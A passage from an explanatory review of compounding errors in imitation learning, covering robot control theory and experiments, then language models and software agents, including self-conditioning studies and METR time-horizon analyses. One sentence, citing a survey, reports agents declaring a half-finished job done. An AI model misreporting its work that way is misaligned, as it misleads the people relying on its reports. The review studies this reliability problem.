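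A drone or a walking robot falls if its controller stops reacting, so blind chunks are no help. For such machines, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower limit that no choice of policy can avoid. Even if the demonstrator controls the machine perfectly, there are tasks on which any learner with only recordings has an extra cost of at least the order of

2^T × e

until this reaches a fixed ceiling. The limit holds for policies that have memory, jump abruptly or act at random. Ignoring the constant, a training error of one in a million takes 20 steps to reach the ceiling.

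The proof requires that the machine can move in enough separate directions, about 43 for a task of 100 steps and 61 for 1,000. With a single direction, the learner can try both corrections and keep the one that works, but with many it can't find the right combination before the error has grown too large. The theorem doesn't contradict the result on spread-out data, because the demonstrations for these tasks lack the spread that result requires.

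The remaining option is to change how the developer collects data. Letting the learner act and asking the demonstrator for corrections, as DAgger does, is one way. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single round of noisy demonstrations can be enough. Like DART, their method adds noise to the demonstrator's controls. The developer records the action the demonstrator intended, and leaves half of the recordings undisturbed. If the machine and the policies are smooth, the demonstrator keeps the machine stable, and σ is the size of the noise, then

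squared distance from the demonstrator's path ≤ constant × T × (squared training error) / σ²

where the distance is again a total over the run, with a cap at each step. Halving the noise makes the bound four times larger, so the noise should be as large as smoothness allows. Zhang and colleagues find that the noise needn't match the learner's errors, as DART's does. Equal noise in every direction is enough, because the machine itself amplifies it most in the directions where the learner's mistakes would grow fastest. Those directions therefore get the most examples of recovery.

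The undisturbed recordings are necessary because noise on a curved path shifts the average position away from where the demonstrator would normally be. On some tasks, a learner trained only on noisy runs still has an error of order σ⁴, even with very many recordings. The theory also assumes that the machine can tolerate the disturbances, and Zhang and colleagues concede that uniform noise may be undesirable for robots doing delicate work.

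### Agents that choose tokens

Many recent robot policies use the same architecture as language models, so developers round each movement to one of a finite set of tokens. The learner can then match the demonstrator's token exactly, and the results for discrete actions apply to its choice of tokens. But the robot carries out the rounded movement, which differs slightly from the one the demonstrator made. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyze this difference. For demonstrators who act partly at random, if the machine is exponentially stable and the policies are smooth in a probabilistic sense, the extra cost is at most of the order of

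T√(log(|Π|/δ) / N) + T²r

where r is the average rounding error, and N, Π and δ are again the number of recordings, the set of candidate policies and the allowed chance of failure. More recordings shrink only the first term. Without stability, the rounding errors can build up as they did for the cart at m = 1.1.

How the developer chooses the tokens also matters. Equal bins keep the rounding error below a fixed limit for every possible movement. A learned set of tokens may keep it small only on average over the demonstrator's movements. Cao and Xie construct a stable task where such a set has a tiny average error, yet the robot loses a constant amount at every step even with unlimited recordings.

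The office agent's clicks don't represent continuous quantities, so the T²ε bound still limits its losses even if the accounting system makes errors grow exponentially. An agent that types order quantities for a warehouse is more like the cart. If it orders slightly too much after each shortage and cuts back too far after each surplus, the swings can grow even though every order is a string of tokens.

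The remedies depend on stability and smoothness, features of physical machines that software often lacks. A stable robot arm drifts back toward its path even while the policy acts without new observations, but if a software agent has opened the wrong account, that account stays open through ten clicks made without checking the screen. Smoothness lets a robot's learner infer the right response to a 3 mm error from examples at 2 mm and 4 mm, but there is no click halfway between "discard" and "submit".

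The problem of indistinguishable machines does carry over. Suppose one company's accounting system discards a half-entered payment when the user leaves it, and another company's system submits it. If no clerk at either company ever left a payment half-entered, the recordings from the two companies could be identical, even though an agent that has to cancel a payment must act differently in each system.

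## Experiments with games, simulated control and robots

The theorems describe the worst task that fits their assumptions and give little information about how often real tasks resemble it. Experiments measure how much compounding errors hurt performance on particular tasks. In some experiments, a cloned policy performed poorly no matter how many demonstrations it received, while in others, making the task longer did not worsen performance.

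### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, Ross and colleagues used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. The kart drove at a fixed speed and the learner only steered. Five times a second, the learner took the screen image, shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, and calculated a steering angle as a weighted sum of the pixel colors. A person provided the correct steering for each image. After each fall, the game put the kart back in the middle of the track, and the score was the average number of falls per lap.

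Behavior cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, so each extra lap added almost no examples of recovering from the edge of the track. DAgger gathered one lap per round, or about 1,000 images. After the first round, the learner drove and the person supplied the steering it should have used. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, the older method that mixes many policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

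This game suits DAgger well because the kart returns to the middle of the track after a fall. A fall therefore does little harm beyond the fall itself, so the recoverability u is small. The test used a single track, so it shows that the learner could recover on a track it had trained on, but not that it could drive on a new one.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and calculate exactly what each button press would do. The learner had to choose buttons from a coarse description of the screen. The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one, and collecting more of them didn't help. DAgger's players also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then showed them which buttons would get them out.

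After 20 rounds of 5,000 situations each, DAgger's player covered an average distance of 2,980 per stage, about 70 percent of the average stage length of 4,200 to 4,300, even though it had learned from 100,000 answers by a near-perfect demonstrator. A simple rule applied to screen features probably can't reproduce a planner that sees the whole game. When the planner made some of the moves in early rounds, the distance rose to 3,030, perhaps because this got Mario unstuck and exposed him to more varied situations. But 3,030 was the best result from nine settings, and a gain of 50 could be luck.

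In the third test, a classifier read about 6,600 handwritten words, one letter at a time from left to right. It got 82 percent of letters right when it looked at each letter separately. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6 percent, even though the classifier was trained with correct previous letters and had to rely on its own guesses in use. DAgger, which trained the classifier with its own guesses as the previous letters, reached 85.5 percent. This removed about 12 percent of the remaining errors, a much smaller gain than in the games. A wrong guess does little harm here because it doesn't change the image of the next letter.

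### Longer tasks at no extra cost

Foster and colleagues varied the length of the task. They used reinforcement learning to train one demonstrator to control Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and another to play the Atari game BeamRider. They cloned each with log loss, using different numbers of recorded runs and different run lengths. The learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrator didn't depend on run length on Walker2d, and it shrank slightly with longer runs on BeamRider.

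These results don't directly contradict the kart experiment, because Ross and colleagues added demonstrations while keeping the task the same, and never tested whether a longer track would need more demonstration laps. But the two papers give very different impressions of behavior cloning, which may be because their designs differ in several ways.

| | Ross and colleagues | Foster and colleagues |
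|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | A person (kart), a planner with access to the game's internal state (Mario) | A policy trained by reinforcement learning |
| Learner | Linear rules on image features | Policies assumed able to represent the demonstrator's |
| Training loss | Squared error (kart), hinge loss (Mario) | Log loss |
| Score | Falls per lap, distance per stage | Shortfall in reward, scaled so that length doesn't affect the possible total |

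Because Foster and colleagues scale the rewards, a flat line in their results can still mean that the total loss grows in proportion to T. For example, if each step offers one unit of reward, an agent that always loses 2 percent of the available reward loses 2 units over 100 steps and 20 over 1,000. Quadratic growth would have appeared as a rising line.

Foster and colleagues point out that, in theory, longer recordings can fail to lower the per-step error for the same number of runs under squared error or hinge loss, even though they contain more information. This can happen even with only two candidate policies, because the steps within a run depend on one another. Log loss avoids the extra penalty for length because it evaluates whole runs.

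The demonstrator and the learner's policy class probably matter more for the kart and Mario. A weighted sum of 475 pixels can't reproduce everything a person does with a joystick, and neither more data nor a different loss would change that. A learner is much more likely to be able to represent a demonstrator that is itself a learned policy. The experiments in *To Distill or Decide?*, in which learners saw only part of the situation, also support this explanation. But none of these experiments changed one of the four factors while holding the other three fixed, so they can't show how much each contributes.

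Foster and colleagues again found that performance depended little on length when a small language model generated text, except on the test of closing nested brackets. The pattern was less clear than in the control tasks. Their results are good evidence that a penalty for length isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence about an agent trained to imitate clerks, who know things the agent never sees.

### When a better fit drives worse

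A learner can also match the recordings closely by learning the wrong rule. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Suppose a recording of 1,000 video frames shows a driver stopping at one red light and braking for 50 frames. A network that can see the driver's previous action could ignore the road and repeat that action. It would be wrong on only two frames, the one where braking starts and the one where it ends, for a per-step error of 0.2 percent. Driving alone, it would never brake, because it would never have braked on the previous frame.

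More recordings of this kind don't expose the rule, because it stays 99.8 percent accurate on them. The mistake comes from giving the network extra information, since without the previous action it would have had to use the traffic light. A test on whole runs would catch the mistake, because the network's actions differ from the driver's in every run that includes a stop. But if the available networks that use traffic lights read them correctly only 99 percent of the time, a training method that minimizes wrong frames will select the one that ignores them.

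Corrections from the demonstrator would help in the same example. When the car runs a red light, the demonstrator labels those frames with braking, although the previous action was to keep driving. This breaks the pattern of each action matching the one before it.

Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe a related failure in simulated driving that they call the inertia problem. A car waiting at a light spends hundreds of frames standing still and very few starting to move. A network can learn from this that a stationary car should stay still, so once the car it controls stops, it may never start again. More hours of city traffic add many more frames of waiting, which can strengthen this false rule.

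Something similar may have happened in the Mario experiment. The learner's inputs included its last six actions, so it may have stayed stuck partly because it kept repeating them. Ross and colleagues attribute the failure to the unfamiliar position next to the obstacle, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Many developers avoid the problem by removing the history from the policy's input. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, the vast majority of imitation policies for robots receive at most the last one or two camera frames because of causal confusion. But people act on what they remember, and a policy that receives only two frames can't distinguish a wait of half a second from a wait of a minute.

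### Why acting in chunks helps robots

Robots with short memories usually do better when they carry out several predicted actions before taking a new observation. According to the theory, one reason is that errors shrink in a stable machine while the policy isn't reacting to them.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested learned policies on a simulated machine of the kind used in their proof, where the demonstrator keeps the sideways position at exactly zero. A network trained with squared error drifted the most. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random controls produced larger errors at first, but these didn't build up. By the end, both random controls and no control at all had smaller errors than every learned policy. A robot that does nothing completes no task, so this comparison only measures drift.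 It confirms that the learned reactions caused the errors to grow on this machine, which was designed to produce that effect.

Lazzati and colleagues studied why chunking helps in more ordinary tasks. They trained diffusion policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and compared chunking with the delayed policies from their theorem, which choose a new action at every step from an older image. If chunking helped only by reducing the number of decisions, delay shouldn't help.

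The table gives success rates in percent for Libero-90, for a smaller set called Libero-10, and for four tasks from another collection, Robomimic. For chunks and delays, it shows the success rate for the best length that Lazzati and colleagues tried.

| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
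| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, delay worked better than chunking, which is strong evidence that committing to a sequence isn't necessary there. On the Robomimic tasks, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like averaging several models. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from the current image, from the one before, and so on, and the errors in these predictions differ somewhat. To test this explanation, they picked a random delay at each step, which uses all the predictions without committing to a sequence. On every task, the results were close to those of chunking.

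Lazzati and colleagues could predict a person's action on held-out recordings more accurately from the image ten steps earlier than from the current one. In one task, the robot has to grasp a drawer handle and pull. The people controlling the robot paused at the handle for several steps, perhaps to check the grip. The image barely changes during the pause, so a policy that receives only the current image starts pulling at a random time. The older image shows the arm still approaching, which indicates how long ago it reached the handle.

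Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much chunking helped and how much older images improved prediction, which suggests that pauses like this are not the whole explanation. On several tasks, the one-step policy predicted the held-out actions about as well as the policies using older images, but chunking still succeeded much more often. The researchers take this as a sign of compounding error. It is also direct evidence against judging a robot by its per-step closeness to people, because policies about equally close on recordings differed widely in how often they completed the task.

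### Demonstrators with hidden habits

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* gives more weight to the demonstrator's memory and less to compounding error. In its main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. The policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions and carried out between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new frames.

The key comparison changed only the demonstrator. With human demonstrations, success was highest when the robot carried out an intermediate number of actions before looking again. With a scripted demonstrator whose actions depended only on the last two frames, the robot did best when it looked again after every action. The researchers then added humanlike habits to the script, including pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up the leg, and the advantage of longer sequences returned.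 On three other tasks, switching from a person to a memoryless script also removed that advantage.

The failures fit this explanation. Robots that were trained on human data and looked again after every action often hovered over the leg and repeated the alignment until time ran out. People had made each of these movements in the same positions, but the robot, unlike a person, did not keep track of what it had already done. It could therefore look quite human throughout on a test that judges each step separately in the situations the robot reaches.

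To test compounding error directly, the researchers used human-gated DAgger, in which a person decides when the demonstrator should take over. They ran the policy, marked the moment in each failed run when someone should have intervened, reset the simulation to that point and recorded a correction. Each of three rounds added 40 corrections to the original 200 demonstrations. If sequences of several actions had helped mainly by limiting compounding error, the corrections should have made them less useful. The sequences became slightly less useful for the memoryless demonstrator, but not for the one with habits.

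The corrections mostly fixed failures such as missed insertions and faulty screwing. They didn't stop the robot from endlessly repeating its alignment, because they came from a demonstrator with the same hidden habits. Relabeling fails for the same reason when clerks rely on phone calls the office agent never hears.

This test provides limited evidence about compounding error in general because it concerns the best number of actions to carry out before looking again. A method can raise the success rate at every setting without changing which setting is best. The test also covers only one task, and resetting the world to just before a mistake is easy in a simulator but impossible after an action such as paying a supplier.

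The amount of data also matters. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy copying the memoryless script did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which the paper attributes to compounding error. Beyond 200 demonstrations, more data made little difference. Lazzati and colleagues had 50 demonstrations per task on Libero, and this much smaller dataset may partly explain why the two papers give compounding error different weight.

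By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that chunking helped on Tool Hang even with a deterministic, memoryless demonstrator. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests that the cause was too little data or the demonstrator's success rate of about 70 percent. The success rate may matter because keeping only the successful runs can make a memoryless demonstrator look as though it acts on hidden information.

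### Giving the robot a longer memory

If missing history is the problem, a robot with a longer memory should be able to look again after every action. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the robot did best with six actions between looks when its memory held 2 frames, and with one or two when it held 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with hidden habits, long-memory policies that took at most three actions between looks reached 93.2 percent success, compared with 90.6 percent for the best two-frame policy.

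The robots were tested on two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and slipping a piece of paper into a small bag. The best two-frame policies succeeded in 75 percent of trials on the pill task and 80 percent on the paper task, while eight-frame policies reached 90 and 85 percent. With only 20 trials per setting, either difference could be chance. The gap was larger on the pill task when the robot took a new observation after every two actions, with success in 50 percent of trials for two frames and 90 percent for eight. That interval gave the eight-frame policies their best result on the task, but the two-frame policies did better with a different interval.

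This partly reverses the earlier advice to withhold history for fear of causal confusion. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* attributes this change to larger datasets, more computing power and better network designs. In some of its experiments, one part of the network handled the most recent frames and another the full history. Training randomly blanked out the output of the first part, so the network couldn't rely on recent frames alone.

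Lazzati and colleagues are more pessimistic, writing that policies given the full history usually perform very poorly because there are so many possible histories that the data contains too few examples of each. The evidence on how the amount of data affects performance is compatible with both positions. With 200 demonstrations from the script with hidden habits, long-memory policies that looked again after fewer than four actions still did worse than those that waited longer, and they did better only with 1,000. On the two real tasks, success at the most reactive setting fell again when the memory grew from 8 frames to 12. An office agent has to remember far more than 20 camera frames, and none of these experiments shows how much data that would take.

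### What happens to a small error

The theory behind action chunking assumes that errors shrink between observations without correction from the policy. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At thousands of points, Goyal added a small error to one action, about the size of the policy's typical prediction error, and compared the resulting run with an undisturbed one. In one version, the robot replayed the remaining actions blindly. In the other, the policy chose a new action at every step. An error counted as growing if the gap between the runs at least doubled over 24 steps, and as shrinking if the gap at least halved, provided that repeated trials agreed well enough.

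In blind replay started from points in the demonstrations, errors grew at 3 to 31 percent of those points, depending on the task, and shrank at no more than 5.5 percent. At the other points, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. At the median point, the fitted growth rates correspond to an error 1.2 to 1.9 times as large after 24 steps.

Growth looked much more common when Goyal fitted only the first eight steps, with errors growing at 40 to 85 percent of points. The gap typically opened quickly and then leveled off. This fits neither the steady shrinkage assumed in the guarantee for chunking nor the unlimited exponential growth of the worst cases. A rate measured over a few steps therefore can't be projected over a whole task.

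Even when the policy replanned, choosing a new action at every step, errors clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 points per task. There were almost no points where an error grew under blind replay but shrank under replanning. More often, replanning turned clear growth into no clear change. A person who saw the gripper drift would bring it back, but these policies had mostly learned what people do when the gripper hasn't drifted. Goyal concludes that developers who want policies to recover from errors should train them on disturbed situations and the corrections needed.

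The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it measures the distance between two runs rather than task success. A gripper that stays 2 mm to the left may still pick up the cup. Each trial contained only one error, whereas a deployed policy keeps making new ones. In the example of the cart that drifts from its line, an error that neither grows nor shrinks corresponds to m = 1. If the cart makes a new 1 mm error in the same direction at every step, it is 100 mm off after 100 steps and 1 m off after 1,000.

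## Experiments with language models and software agents

A language model chooses each word using the text so far, including any wrong words it has already written. Its mistakes can therefore worsen its later inputs, as a robot's can, and researchers have measured how much this shortens the tasks that language models can finish.

For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text, so training the model to predict the next token of their text is behavior cloning. The usual loss is log loss.

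A software agent's actions are commands, and each command is a string of tokens. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) describe training such an agent in these terms in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the agent gives each token of a 50-token command a probability of 0.999, it reproduces the whole command 95 percent of the time. A run of 20 such commands has a horizon T of 20 if each command counts as a step, or 1,000 if each token does.

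During training, every token follows text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and it is a form of covariate shift. Kääriäinen's alternating sequence, where one wrong output makes the following ones wrong too, is a simple example. In plain text generation, the effect of each action is known, because the token is added to the text. But when an agent runs a command, the reply depends on files it may never have read.

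### The argument that long outputs must fail

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in a 2023 talk that this kind of error dooms language models that write one token at a time. If each token has a chance ε of taking the answer off course, and nothing later can bring it back, the chance that an answer of T tokens is still correct is

(1 − ε)^T

For ε = 0.001, the chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a mistake is about 0.005 percent. The same arithmetic applied to the office agent that never recovered from its first mistake. The chance of a faultless run shrinks exponentially with its length T, but the expected cost grows at most with the square of T. Neither result means that the error itself grows exponentially, as it can in physical control.

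Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to reach a more optimistic conclusion. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε), or about 0.69/ε

Under LeCun's formula, an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right has about a 50 percent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent accuracy, the same chance extends to 693 steps, and at 99.99 percent to 6,931. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. So even if the formula is right, it sets a fixed limit on task length only if ε, the error rate per step, stops falling.

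The formula also treats every error as permanent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps in a 1,000-step task. If it can't repair any of them, it succeeds in about 0.004 percent of runs. If it immediately repairs nine in ten and the rest are permanent, it succeeds in 37 percent. The success rate still declines exponentially with task length, but ten times more slowly. Suppose instead that every mistake is repairable, and that the agent has a 50 percent chance of fixing an outstanding one at each step. About 2 percent of runs then end with an unrepaired mistake, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

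In ordinary writing, many departures from what a person would have written aren't errors. The ε in LeCun's argument includes only tokens that ruin the answer, so the rate at which a model fails to predict human text doesn't measure it.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks for language-model agents, describes failures that don't fit a fixed chance of error per step. An agent may lose track of an earlier decision, drift from its goal, or declare a half-finished job done. Chen and colleagues report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps, so the error rate doesn't depend on the model alone. They also find that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside evidence. They leave open whether any general theory can predict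 reliability on long tasks.

### Keeping a running total

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

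All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, its chance would have stayed above 50 percent until turn 69. Larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than smaller ones, even when both started out almost perfect.

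A wrong total makes later totals wrong too, which could make the model seem to be getting worse at arithmetic. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately. If the total should be 40 but the model has reported 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as a correct update. Update accuracy still fell as the task went on.

Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy. The model might become less accurate as the text grows longer, or its earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. To separate these effects, they replaced the model's past answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased, an effect they call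 self-conditioning.

Making the models larger helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors. This is strong evidence that errors are not independent, at least for models that answer immediately, because the researchers changed the history instead of only observing that mistakes cluster.

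### Why a good imitator might repeat mistakes

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning arises because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text. For example, suppose 95 percent of the people who write such records get 1 percent of their totals wrong, and the other 5 percent get 30 percent wrong. A perfect predictor assigns a 2.5 percent probability to an error on the first line. After one error, it assigns a 19 percent probability to another, because the writer is now more likely than not to be in the careless group.

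That inference is sound when a person wrote the first line. When the model wrote it, the mistake isn't evidence about any person, but a model trained only to predict text makes the same inference. If this explanation is right, self-conditioning can occur even when the model imitates people perfectly at every step. A test that compares the agent with people one step at a time, in situations the agent reaches, could miss it, because people with records like the agent's also make many mistakes.

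The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the text, or that earlier turns may have influenced them less because the system removed their earlier reasoning from the history.

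Other remedies worked less well. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing helped some Gemma3 models at first, but used up the available text length sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns improved accuracy, but only because the latest total contains everything the task requires. An office agent shown only its last few steps would have no record of the approvals it had requested earlier.

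Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each addition had the same independent chance of error, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 additions. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't sum more than six. These models date from 2025, so the figures show how much the limit varies rather than what it is now.

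Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, which may allow several correct approaches and many kinds of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore examined records of failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, which simulates online shopping, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. This evidence is weaker because an agent can repeat a failed action for other reasons. For example, the robots that kept realigning the table leg had no memory of their earlier attempts.

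### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, has collected the best-known data on how success changes with task length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model has a predicted 50 percent chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert needs to complete the task, and most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

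Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argues that a constant failure rate explains the data from METR's first 170 tasks. An agent would then have the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human, and its 50 percent horizon would be a half-life. Doubling a task's length would square the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

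Ord's model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated these horizons at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He suggested that long tasks may consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes. But he called the evidence only suggestive, since he hadn't formally compared his curve with METR's.

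He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which allows this rate to change. If h is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. The table shows how much the value of k matters away from the 50 percent horizon.

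| Task length | Constant rate, k = 1 | AI agents, k = 0.6 | Humans, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of the horizon | 99.3% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

With k = 0.6, an agent is much more likely to succeed on very long tasks than LeCun's formula predicts, but less likely to succeed on short ones. The difference on short tasks matters to a company that needs an agent to succeed 99 percent of the time. If the 50 percent horizon is two hours, the 99 percent horizon is about 104 seconds of human work with a constant failure rate and about 6 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows which of the two curves is right at that level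 of reliability.

### Running the same task twice

A failure rate that declines across tasks doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they proceed through any one task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would succeed at 59 percent of one-hour tasks, 47 percent of two-hour tasks and 38 percent of four-hour tasks. A constant rate across all tasks that matched the one-hour result would predict 35 percent and 12 percent for the longer tasks. The agent appears to improve because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy kind.

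Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that none of the curves METR and Ord use can rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however accurately researchers measure success on tasks of different lengths.

Repeated runs provide additional information. If an agent fails at a constant rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 47 percent, the same as the success rate at two hours. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided that the mixture is the same at every length and the runs are independent. In Zhao's main model, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length

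2^(1/k) × t

If the failure rate rises during a task, for instance with a Weibull shape parameter of k = 2, an agent is as likely to succeed at two one-hour tasks as at one task of about 1.4 hours.

Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose failure rate clearly declined within tasks. When Zhao compared runs launched at different times, the estimates suggested a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in the older data, and for three of the five models that could be compared in the newer data. But when Zhao compared all runs, using only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

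A rising failure rate would fit compounding error, but a task that takes a person twice as long may also be more than twice as hard for an agent, even if the agent's error rate stays constant during a run. Zhao's method can't distinguish between these explanations because METR never tests the same task at several lengths. Zhao's paper is also a preprint, and it discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation and drafting. Its negative result, that METR's curves don't show declining failure rates within tasks, is more secure.

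METR's repeated runs are clear evidence against a simple version of the exponential argument, in which an agent is equally likely to fail at any task of a given length. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 percent chance on every task, six runs of the same task would all have the same result only about 3 percent of the time. Running an agent again therefore does little to fix many failures, because it keeps failing on the same tasks.

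### What the horizons measure

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. Because the horizon is measured in human time rather than steps, a constant rate of failure per human minute isn't the same as a constant ε per action. METR wouldn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could easily divide them up and work at the same time.

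METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons to vary greatly between fields, and found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

METR (2026) lowered its estimates of recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent after correcting a modeling mistake. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change how fast they double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen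 and Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks get little harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR added longer, more open-ended tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still improved exponentially at some tasks but remained weaker on work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. A commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. The horizons are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often an office agent would fail over weeks of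 work.

### How much of a demonstration to copy

Developers often train software agents on recordings of a stronger model, called the teacher, rather than recordings of a person. Dang and colleagues studied how much of each recording to use. The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the model they trained, called the student, was Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They kept only recordings of completed runs, cut them off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, and trained a separate student on each version. Each student then made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer terminal.

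| | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time, hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
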